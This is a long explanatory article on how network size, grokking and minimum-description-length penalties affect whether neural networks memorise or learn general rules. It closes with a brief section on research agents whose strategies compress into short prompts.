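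Adding layers to a network while reducing the number of revisions it makes increases its parameters without changing the amount of computation very much. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained networks on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and tested them on 423,000 others. A network with two layers and 5 million parameters solved 87.4 per cent of the test puzzles. One with four layers, 10 million parameters and fewer revisions solved 79.5 per cent. Replacing the two-layer network with separate networks for the notes and the draft also doubled the parameters, and lowered the score to 82.4 per cent.

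Halving the number of parameters didn't change whether the network could memorise the answers. If a puzzle has 55 empty squares, its answer takes at most 55 × log₂ 9, or about 174 bits, so 1,000 answers take at most about 174,000 bits. At two bits per parameter, even the smaller network could store 10 million bits. Training also used 1,000 shuffled versions of every puzzle, and storing all of those answers separately would take about 174 million bits, far too many for either network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the small network does better because larger ones overfit when there is too little data, but admits to having no theory that explains it.

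Other choices mattered as much as size. Leaving out the step that averages the weights during training lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of layers did. The version that did best on Sudoku replaced the transformer's attention mechanism with a simpler layer suited to small grids. That version solved no mazes 30 squares across, while one with attention solved 85.3 per cent. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several successors, and most of the changes it describes are to how the repetition works or how the network learns from it.

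The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, was tested on ARC-AGI, two sets of puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another from two or three examples. It scored 44.6 per cent on the first set and 7.8 per cent on the harder second one. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison with large language models of 2025, it beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0 and 4.9. But xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 66.7 and 16.0, and a custom system built on Grok 4 had reached 79.6 and 29.4. The comparison is rough, because the large models had general training beforehand and wrote out their reasoning, while the tiny network learned from a small set of puzzles and answered directly. Its scores are remarkable given its size and training data, but they aren't evidence that large models are too big to find the rules in such puzzles.

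### Little data, many passes and exact rules

The experiments in which a smaller network did better have a good deal in common.

| Experiment | Training data | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| *Too Big to Think* | 196 arithmetic problems | about 15,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, real graph | 310,116 facts | about 30 |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau, Sudoku | 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 shuffled versions | 60,000 |

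The datasets are small enough for quite modest networks to store as a lookup table, and the many passes give training time to build one. In the urn experiments the individual draws are always new, but the same urns recur, which has a similar effect. Large language models mostly train on far more text with far fewer repetitions. Finzi and colleagues expect larger models to have smaller generalisation gaps when the data grow along with the model. The difference between the two settings may be smaller than it looks, because well-known facts appear many times in different words in a large collection of text. Wang and colleagues make this point in defence of their repeated passes, but caution that their results probably don't apply directly to ordinary language models.

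The arithmetic and Sudoku rules in these experiments also have no exceptions, so a network that learns them can get every training example right, even if it is too small to memorise the answers. Where a rule has exceptions, a network too small to store them will make mistakes even on cases it has practised. An agent that replays 500 fixed levels of a video game also sees a small dataset many times, but few games have a short rule that wins every level.

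## How does size affect whether training finds the table or the rule first?

A network with room for both the table and the rule may learn one and later replace it with the other. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems. The networks solved every training problem while doing no better than chance on held-out ones, but after much more training they solved the held-out ones perfectly too. This late generalisation, called grokking, took longer when there were fewer training problems. A test for memorisation can therefore give opposite results at different points in the same training run, so the effect of size may depend on when training stops.

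### How a network adds on a clock

Most experiments on grokking use modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is once round the clock plus 37 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such additions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these additions, with weight decay. The transformer soon got all of the training additions right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

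The network had enough room to store the table. The training answers contain about 26,000 bits, and a transformer with the dimensions Nanda and colleagues give has about 226,000 parameters, so the table needed little more than a tenth of a bit per parameter.

By examining the weights, the researchers worked out how the trained network adds:

1. The first layer turns each number into an angle. In one version, every step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. The layer represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
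2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes the cosine of the gap between the combined angle and the angle for c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when there is no gap. Since 113 steps make exactly 14 full circles, 150 and 37 have the same angle, so 37 gets the top score for 100 + 50.
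4. The network does this with five step sizes at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113) and adds the scores.

One step size would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With steps of 14/113 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. If all five step sizes count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4. Removing the five step sizes from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

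The rule works for all 12,769 pairs and gets no longer when there are more training problems. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which step sizes the network ended up using, they could measure how much of the rule was present in copies saved earlier in training. The network memorised first. The rule then developed gradually, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed low because the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy jumped last, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised, and grokking did not occur without regularisation.

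*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes grokking as the controlled setting where measurements of this kind have worked most completely. But these measurements depend on knowing the rule the network ends up learning, so they can't easily be used to predict whether a network is about to find one.

### Why the rule replaces the table

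Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for the switch. They treat the table and the rule as two circuits, mechanisms inside the same network that each produce an answer. After a network gets every training problem right, training can still reduce the error by making the network give those answers more confidently, which usually requires larger weights. But weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights.

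Suppose the table needs weights whose squares add up to 200 to reach a given confidence, and the rule needs only 100. Shifting from the table to the rule then halves the penalty on the weights without changing the training error. Training therefore keeps strengthening the rule after the error is almost zero, if the rule has already begun to form.

In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues fixed the memorising and generalising circuits in advance and let training adjust only how strongly each contributed. When the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, test error fell late, as in grokking. Test error never fell when they made that circuit less efficient, and it fell at once when both circuits were equally quick to learn. These results show that differences in efficiency and learning speed are together enough to produce grokking, but the model was too simple to predict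 how long real networks take to grok.

The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Each additional training problem gives the table one more answer to store, which requires larger weights, while the rule already covers it. With only a few problems, the table needs smaller weights than the rule. At some critical dataset size the two need weights of the same size, and above it the rule needs smaller ones. This is close to the MDL argument about when a rule becomes shorter than a table, with the size of the weights in place of the number of bits.

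Varma and colleagues used the theory to make two predictions, which they then confirmed. The first is that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on much less data than the critical size, even though it sees no new problems that might make it forget the rule. They call this ungrokking. The second is that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data may end up with a mixture of both circuits, and one of their networks settled at 83 per cent accuracy on held-out problems. The theory also predicts that stronger weight decay leaves the critical size unchanged, because it penalises both circuits more heavily.

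The theory doesn't include any limit on how much the network can store. It might also explain why the largest network in *Too Big to Think* never solved the withheld problems, even with much longer training. That experiment had only 200 possible problems, and Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even the full set may be smaller than the critical number.

### Complexity rises and then falls

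DeMoss and colleagues point out that a network with small weights can still be complex, because it can store a lot of information in the weights' later decimal places. They instead used their compression method to track the description length of transformers as they trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

In the networks that grokked, complexity rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation also became more complex as they memorised, but they mostly stayed that way and never generalised. The number of parameters was the same throughout, so a network can become much simpler without getting smaller.

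The clearest results came from networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained with their own penalty, which favours weight matrices that a few patterns can summarise. Their compression method exploits the same property, so a fall in measured complexity partly reflects the penalty's design. A cruder measure, based only on rounding the weights, did not detect the pattern in complexity in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Even the simplest networks were far too complex for the Occam bound to guarantee anything with so few training problems.

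### Is grokking a kind of double descent?

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that grokking has the same cause as double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. They suggest that a network quickly learns some simple patterns that generalise, then memorises, and finally learns patterns that take longer to learn but generalise well, and that training eventually favours.

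A network learning division on a 97-hour clock goes through all three stages. It soon learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which briefly lifts its held-out accuracy above chance. It then memorises the training problems and does worse than chance on the other held-out problems. Much later, it learns to divide. Davies and colleagues also trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, the error on held-out problems fell, rose steeply around the size at which the networks could fit the training data, and fell again for the larger networks, which had learned to divide.

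Power and colleagues took the opposite view, that grokking is distinct because it happens far beyond the point where a network can fit its data. Weight decay is another difficulty. Davies and colleagues cite studies of double descent in which weight decay stopped networks learning the slower patterns, whereas in grokking it speeds up that learning. They suggest it does so by hindering memorisation.

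The mathematical model by Davies and colleagues adds only limited support. It can produce either curve, depending on how successful they make the different patterns, so it shows that one process could cause both curves, but not that it does. It also assumes that whether a network gets a problem right depends on whether that problem was in the training set. They acknowledge that this makes no sense for real data, since a network's answer depends only on its parameters and the problem.

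### A race between memorising and learning the rule

If a network learns whichever solution is quicker to learn, size could matter even when there is room for both. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests this with division on clocks with a prime number of hours, p. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. On a 113-hour clock, 1/2 is 57, because 2 × 57 = 114, which wraps around to 1. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half the problems, using ten random starts for each size. They varied the width (how many numbers represent each symbol inside the network) from 10 to 1,000.

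The smallest networks couldn't learn even the training problems in the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones learned to solve the training and held-out problems at the same time. The largest ones grokked, meaning they learned to solve the training problems first and the held-out ones later.

The argument for small networks suggests that the second change should come when a network is large enough to hold the table. For p = 113, the table has 6,328 training problems. Each answer takes log₂ 115, or 6.85, bits because the network has symbols for the 113 numbers and for the division and equals signs, so the table contains about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, about 55,000 parameters should be enough to hold it.

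The first networks to solve both kinds of problem had slightly fewer than the 55,000 parameters needed for the table, so they had found something more compact. But networks well above that size also generalised without delay. All ten runs were delayed only once the width reached 62, or about 138,000 parameters. Limited capacity can't explain why the networks in between learned the rule at once, because they had enough parameters for the table.

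Song and Ye's explanation is that these networks memorise too slowly. They timed memorisation separately by training networks on random data containing as many bits as the division answers, and counting epochs until training accuracy reached 99 per cent. The time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 × f)

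They also fitted a formula for the time a network with P parameters takes to learn division:

epochs to learn the rule ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.11)

For p = 113, f is about 55,000 divided by the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Share of capacity (f) | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,100 | 240 |
| 220,000 | 0.25 | 190 | 110 |

Doubling the number of parameters makes learning the rule about twice as fast, but memorising 16 times as fast. Memorising is therefore slower than learning the rule in small networks but faster in large ones. The same reasoning could explain why the smallest network in *Too Big to Think* solved the withheld problems even though it probably had enough capacity to memorise its training set.

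This is a different reason to expect rules from small networks, and it has different practical consequences. The larger network in the results table learns the rule in fewer epochs than the smaller one, but it also memorises sooner. If the developers stop training as soon as the network solves the training problems, the larger network may be left with the memorised table. If they continue for long enough with suitable regularisation, it will probably find the rule.

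### How slow is memorising?

The gap between 3,100 epochs and 240 is less certain than it looks, because Song and Ye scored training accuracy with dropout on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Song and Ye report that scoring with it off makes memorising appear 2 to 14 times as fast, with the largest change in narrow networks. The full factor of 14 would cut 3,100 epochs to about 220, close to the 240 needed to learn the rule.

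However, the formula leaves out runs that had not finished memorising by the time limit, usually 5,000 epochs. When Song and Ye let two runs with about 114,000 parameters continue, the runs finished memorising after 10,416 and 11,724 epochs. Even a fourteenth of either figure is more than 700, so the rule probably did come first at this size, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

Networks with about 92,000 and 99,000 parameters had not memorised the random data after 30,000 epochs, although their estimated capacity was well over one and a half times what was needed. It is hard to tell whether they were learning too slowly or were too small, because the capacity estimate includes partly learned answers, while memorising here means getting 99 per cent right. A network might have enough capacity by that estimate and still be too small to reach 99 per cent.

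The delays that Song and Ye count as grokking are also often tiny. At a width of 64, or about 146,000 parameters, the shortest delay in ten runs was three epochs. A network of that size took about 800 epochs to memorise random data, and the formula predicts about 180 epochs for learning to divide, so it can hardly have stored the whole table before it found the rule. Larger networks had clearer delays. One with about 554,000 parameters fitted its training problems by epoch 55 and the held-out ones by epoch 95. That 40-epoch delay is still far shorter than the thousands of epochs in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, even allowing for Song and Ye's networks making 13 adjustments per epoch instead of one.

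Their definition of grokking also affects the size at which it appears to begin. A size counts as grokking only if all ten of its runs were delayed, so a size with nine delayed runs can still count as generalising immediately. On a 149-hour clock, one size had six delayed runs and four with no delay.

### Predicting when grokking begins

Song and Ye compared the model size at which grokking began with the crossing point, the size at which the table and the rule take equally long to learn, for ten primes from 97 to 139. The two sizes rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the crossing point. The crossing point also predicted the onset better than did the size at which the table would just fit. These results support the idea that speed matters as well as capacity, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests,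 because the time to learn the rule and the grokking delay both come from the same record of held-out accuracy.

A harder test used larger primes. The number of problems grows roughly with the square of p, so the training answers contain about 147,000 bits on a 197-hour clock, more than three times as many as on a 113-hour clock. This slows memorising at every network size. To make their prediction, Song and Ye refitted the memorising formula using only cases where the data would fill at least 22 per cent of the network's estimated capacity, which gave 2.94 × e^(15.5 × f). Combined with the formula for learning the rule, this implies that once p passes about 168 (95 per cent interval 149 to 193), memorising is slower than learning the rule at every network size, so no network should grok reliably.

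At p = 197, Song and Ye first tried 18 sizes between 110,000 and 10 million parameters. None had a delay in all ten runs, and neither did any size they tested at 193 or 199. But five sizes did at other primes above the predicted limit of p = 168, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Some runs at 197 were also delayed by a few epochs, and at one extra size eight of the ten were. When they measured the two times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, they found a crossing point in every case, although the formulas predicted none. Reliable grokking seems to become rarer as p grows, but there is no sharp limit at 168.

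Giving the networks less data should bring grokking back, because a shorter table is quicker to memorise. Grokking did return in tests on the 197-hour clock, with five random starts per size.

| Share of problems used for training | Parameters at which grokking began |
|---|---|
| 40% | 760,000 |
| 30% | 210,000 |
| 25% | 110,000 |

Varma and colleagues also conclude that more data favours the rule, but for a different reason. In their theory, more data makes the table harder to maintain, whereas here it makes the table slower to build.

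Song and Ye acknowledge that their prediction would need adjusting for every new training method, because changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the arithmetic operation moved the onset of grokking relative to the crossing point. For networks with more than two layers, they could locate both points in only 1 of 20 cases. They also acknowledge that they can't separate learning the rule from any memorising that happens at the same time, and that their theory doesn't explain the formula for learning the rule.

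In a side result, some of their networks grokked with weight decay set to zero. Those networks still had dropout, so the result is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that grokking requires some regularisation, but it suggests that a penalty on large weights isn't the only kind that works.

### Beyond clock arithmetic

Grokking also occurs in models other than transformers, including some that aren't neural networks. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the transformer design caused grokking until others found it in simpler networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They suggest that it could occur in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity.

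Researchers have mostly had to induce grokking when using more natural data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the size of the weights at the start of training controls the effect. Liu and colleagues found that training error is usually low for any weights above a certain size, while test error is lowest at an intermediate size. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalise. These experiments show that grokking can happen outside arithmetic, but not that it is common in ordinary training. *Beyond Progress Measures* notes that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks.

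There is broader evidence that size affects how fast networks memorise. Song and Ye cite a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues, who compared networks trained on real and noisy data and found that extra capacity sped up learning more when the data were noisy. The racing account depends on this difference, since noise has to be memorised. Song and Ye also cite Tirumala and colleagues (2022), who found that larger language models memorise their training text faster.

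The account is harder to apply to the main training run of a large language model. Such a model usually can't hold all its training text, so it can't memorise everything first and generalise later. Something similar could still happen with a smaller set of facts or problems that the text repeats many times. The closest experiment that Song and Ye mention is by Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied grokking in transformers that had to combine and compare invented facts. Song and Ye say researchers working with natural data would first need to define and measure how long a model takes to generalise, which they describe as a major project.

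## Can a penalty on complexity do what a limit on parameters does?

In Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiments, weight decay removed memorised answers from networks that had far more capacity than memorising the answers required. A designer who wants a network to learn a general rule instead of memorising answers may therefore be able to keep the network large and penalise complicated solutions.

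- Limit: minimise the training error, with complexity no greater than C
- Penalty: minimise the training error + λ × complexity

The penalty adds λ to the error for each unit of complexity. If the penalty and the limit measure complexity in the same way, a solution that minimises this total also has the lowest error of any solution at least as simple. A limit set at that solution's complexity would therefore allow the same choice.

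In practice, a limit differs from a penalty because it requires the designer to know in advance how complicated the right solution is. Mingard and colleagues' learners usually couldn't fit the data when the limit was too low, and some of them did badly when it was too high. With a penalty, the data help determine how complicated the solution should be. Minimum description length (MDL) gives a bit of model the same weight as a bit of error, so the penalty's weight, λ, is 1.

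But the usual limit counts parameters and the usual penalties measure the size of weights. Neither of these is description length.

### What the usual penalties restrict

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and in its simplest form has the same effect as weight decay. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Neither measures how many bits it takes to specify a weight. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* with the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. They write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode its numerator and denominator. The first weight is 1/10, which takes about 13 bits in their code. The second is 1,117/50,000, which takes about 57 bits, even though its L2 penalty is about 20 times smaller.

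An L1 penalty also pushes many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the network's description because a missing connection needs no number. But Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could in principle store an entire text in the digits of a single remaining weight.

Dropout trains a network with random parts switched off, which discourages reliance on any one part. The network can compensate by storing the same information in several places, which if anything makes its description longer.

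Adding noise to the weights comes closest to limiting the number of bits they can hold. If the noise blurs each weight by 0.05 in either direction, a weight between 0 and 1 has about ten distinguishable values and can hold 3.3 bits. But a weight between 0 and 100 has about 1,000 and can hold ten bits, so a network can store more bits despite the noise by using larger weights. The noisy-weight method of Hinton and van Camp prevents this by penalising precision relative to a range chosen in advance.

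### Training networks to have short descriptions

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks to minimise the MDL total itself. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry some memory from each step to the next. Their task was to predict each next symbol in strings from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One such language, aⁿbⁿ, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A network that has counted the a's can predict everything after the first b.

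The description of a network listed its units, their connections and their weights, and the function that each unit applied to its input. A plain sum cost nothing extra, while a step function cost eight bits. Lan and colleagues searched for short totals with a genetic algorithm:

1. Create 125,000 small random networks, divided into 250 groups.
2. Pick two networks from a group and compare their MDL totals.
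3. Copy the better one with a random change, such as a new connection or a different weight, and discard the worse one.
4. Repeat this for 25,000 generations, occasionally moving networks between groups.

For comparison, they trained ordinary recurrent networks in 84 configurations, varying the design, size and penalty. They picked the best network of each kind by its test results, which favours both kinds.

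| Task | Training examples | MDL accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100 | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Adding binary numbers | 400 | 100% | 79.4% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |

The 99.8 per cent score on aⁿbⁿ is weak evidence of counting. The test strings had about 500 b's on average, so a network that always predicted another b would miss only the end of each string and would also score about 99.8 per cent.

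The MDL network for aⁿbⁿ counts with a single hidden unit, whose value rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. It predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could prove it correct for strings of any length. In the set of 100 training strings, the longest run of a's was 14.

Nested brackets of two kinds, such as [()], are harder because the network has to remember which kind to close next. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that did this, with a total of 147,804 bits. The search returned a network with a total of 148,497 bits. The correct network was therefore better by 693 bits under the objective, but the search never found it.

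### Starting from the right answer

Abudy and colleagues removed this difficulty by starting their searches from a network that already solved the task exactly. They used six languages, including bracketed sums and a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". In one experiment they fixed each network's architecture, so the genetic algorithm could change only the weights and biases. In the runs without a penalty, description length was capped at about three times that of the exact solution.

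The table gives the number of bits in each final network. The percentage in brackets is how far the network's error on test strings was above the lowest possible error.

| Language | Exact solution | MDL | L1 | L2 | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 217 (0.2%) | 268 (0.1%) | 385 (0.2%) |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 490 (0.0%) | 1,202 (2.8%) | 1,426 (11.2%) | 1,731 (19.5%) |
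| Bracketed sums | 967 | 635 (0.1%) | 1,420 (0.4%) | 1,553 (5.1%) | 2,890 (21.3%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 552 (0.8%) | 1,491 (12.7%) | 1,704 (39.3%) | 2,610 (38.4%) |

The choice of penalty hardly mattered on aⁿbⁿ, but on the harder languages every method except minimum description length (MDL) moved the network away from a solution it already had.

The last column shows that small networks can still memorise. These networks had the architecture of the exact solution, so a limit on parameters could hardly have been better chosen, but they memorised by storing more digits in their weights. For toy English, the network used 1,740 extra bits to shorten the description of the training sentences by only 74. MDL would have penalised this because it made the total description longer. The ceiling on bits didn't help much either, because it was three times too high and the toy English network used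 all of it.

The search under MDL did not always keep the exact solution. When the algorithm could also change the architecture, it replaced the 579-bit network for two kinds of brackets with a 327-bit network whose test error was 2 per cent above the minimum. Describing the training data with the shorter network took only nine more bits, so its MDL score was better. With about 20 times as much data, the nine bits would have become about 180, and the 490-bit exact solution in the table would probably have scored better than the 327-bit network.

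Abudy and colleagues also trained some exact solutions with gradient descent, the standard method of making small adjustments that reduce the error. On single brackets, the test error rose from 0.8 per cent above the minimum to 1.0 with no penalty, 4.4 with L2 and 5.0 with L1. The penalties were pulling the weights away from the values that the counter needed. This was not memorisation, because the error on the training data rose under both penalties too. Both penalties had an untuned strength of 1, and weaker ones would presumably have raised the error less. But Lan and colleagues tried strengths down to 0.01 in their earlier comparison, and no ordinary network was perfect.

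### Why gradient descent struggles with description length

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the total. This works for a penalty on squared weights, which changes smoothly, but not for a penalty on the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction. That number jumps up and down with tiny changes in the weight, so there is no slope to follow. For example, 1/2 takes about 9 bits, 0.501 (501/1,000) takes about 41, and 0.51 (51/100) takes about 29.

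In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) hand-built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to recognise aⁿbⁿ (a run of a's followed by the same number of b's). They plotted how each penalty changed as they varied the network's weights. The L1 and L2 penalties formed smooth surfaces, while the description length was so jagged that they call it "hostile to gradient methods". The hand-built network was an optimum for minimum description length (MDL) but not for the usual objectives, even with dropout or early stopping. The best LSTM they trained in the usual way first failed at 73 a's, just past the 71 in the longest string they had used to check its progress.

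Lan and colleagues also concede that gradient descent would probably never reach the most extreme solutions, which store a great deal of information in one small weight. This weakens the case against ordinary penalties, since ordinary training may avoid some of the memorisation that its objective permits simply by searching badly.

The genetic algorithm needs no gradients, but it is slow. Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours on each search, while their gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Their largest exact solution takes fewer than 1,000 bits to describe, so this method is far from usable on a network with millions of parameters.

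Another option is to penalise a smooth substitute for description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* constructs one for transformers that penalises weights less if they cluster around a few shared values. It tests the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The test strings had lengths outside the range used in training.

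| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Error only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective favours the hand-set solution by a factor of about 3,000, but training from random weights did not come close to finding that solution. In a simpler network, the shared values had merged into a single cluster, so precise weights incurred a large penalty, which seems to have left the search stuck.

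### Compressing one puzzle at a time

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) had more success with a smooth objective by designing the network around it. Their system, CompressARC, solves the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI with 76,000 parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as the Tiny Recursive Model. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle. The aim is to find a short program that prints all the puzzle's grids and can print anything in place of the missing answer.

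1. The system draws a block of random numbers, called z, from a distribution that it can adjust.
2. The network turns z into a prediction for every square of every grid, including the missing one.
3. The system counts the bits needed to specify z, which is a measure of how far the adjusted distribution has moved from plain noise.
4. It adds the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known squares. The missing grid adds nothing, because any answer is allowed there.
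5. Gradient descent adjusts the distribution and the weights to reduce the total, 2,000 times in all.

In one puzzle, every object moves one square to the right. Describing the input and output grids separately would mean describing each object twice. If the network learns the shift, z only has to describe the inputs. Applying the same shift to the test input requires no additional bits, while any other answer would require some.

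The total does not include the network's weights, which have more than enough capacity to memorise the known grids. Seven known grids of ten by ten squares contain about 2,300 bits, while 76,000 parameters could hold about 150,000 at two bits each. The network's design is the main thing that prevents memorisation. The network treats all colours alike, and largely does the same for rotations and reflections, so its weights can't easily record that a particular square is red. That information has to come from z, where it adds to the total.

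CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set, with two guesses allowed per puzzle, and took about 20 minutes on each. A standard image network trained on the same information solved 0.75 per cent. This comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the design, which Liao and Gu refined using the benchmark's training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, lists the work as the third-placed paper and calls its generalisation remarkable for such a small network. The score is modest in absolute terms, since a large language model had reached 87.5 per cent in 2024.

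### Charging an agent for looking

A designer can also penalise the information that an agent takes from its observations. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) do this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* by converting each observation into a noisy summary and penalising the amount of information the summary keeps. Noise causes a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions determine what data it collects, and an agent that acts badly collects poor data. Their method therefore uses the noise only when adjusting the parameters, not while the agent acts. It improved results on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game.

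Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, extend the idea to whole sequences of actions. At each step, the agent receives

reward − λ × [log₂ φ(z | s) − log₂ m(z | previous z, previous action)]

Here s is what the agent observes and z is its summary of s. The encoder φ gives the probability of z given s. The model m gives the probability of z before the agent observes s, based on its previous summary and action. The average difference between the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities is the number of bits that observing s adds.

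Suppose z records only whether the way to the right is open, and the agent reads this without error, so that log₂ φ is zero. In a long corridor, the model might assign a probability of 0.99 to a wall on the right. Seeing the wall then takes log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits. At a junction where a wall and an opening are equally likely, looking takes one bit. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 2 points for a route with 20 such junctions and 0.5 for a route with five. The agent can therefore use fewer bits by predicting better or by choosing a route on which there is less to find out. Eysenbach and colleagues report that their agents earned up to five times as much reward as agents with a standard information bottleneck at similar levels of compression, and that they were also more robust.

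But this penalty doesn't depend on how much the agent has stored. If the maze agent trains on 1,000 mazes, a wall-follower still has to look at all 20 junctions, which could take 20 bits. An agent with a lookup table needs about ten bits to recognise which maze it is in and can then walk the rest of the route without looking, so the penalty would favour the table. In games where recognising a level means picking up details of the scenery that don't affect the best action, the penalty is more likely to favour the rule.

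*Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2022) does penalise an agent for the information it stores. An agent that faces several tasks learns a default policy for all of them and a separate policy for each. The method penalises the task policies for departing from the default, and the default for its own complexity. This is close to a two-part description, with the default as the rule and the departures as the corrections. A habit that helps in every task is worth putting in the default, because the penalty for it then applies only once. In simple grid worlds and simulated robots, the method helped agents learn new tasks faster.

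### A small network that generates a large one

The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list every connection, so it must contain rules for growing them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of this arrangement, in which a small "genomic" network receives the labels of two units in a large network and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

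The genomic network can have far fewer parameters than the layer it generates. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. Each unit's label takes ten bits, so the genomic network needs 20 inputs for a pair of units. With 30 hidden units, it would have 661 parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as the layer.

This hard limit applies to the description of the large network, not to its number of connections, so the large network can start from the generated weights and then train all of them freely. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard designs by orders of magnitude, and the generated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. The generated weights also gave the network a better start on new tasks when the problems were complex, but not when they were simple, so compression alone does not guarantee a solution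 that transfers.

### Research agents whose strategies fit in a few tokens

Some current agents do machine learning research. They write a training program, check the resulting model on a validation set, revise the program and try again, sometimes hundreds of times. Each check gives the agent a little information about the validation set, so the agent could in principle produce a model that does well on those examples but worse on others. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests whether agents avoid this overfitting because successful strategies have short descriptions.

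An "explorer" agent running on a Claude Opus model searched for good models on eight datasets of text, images and tables. Each time it improved on its best score, another agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent then received the prompt and the training data, but not the explorer's code or the validation set. The reproducers came within 5 per cent of the explorer's result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, they only matched the explorer's first attempt.

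In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. Sixteen tokens were enough to reproduce its result, but eight were not.

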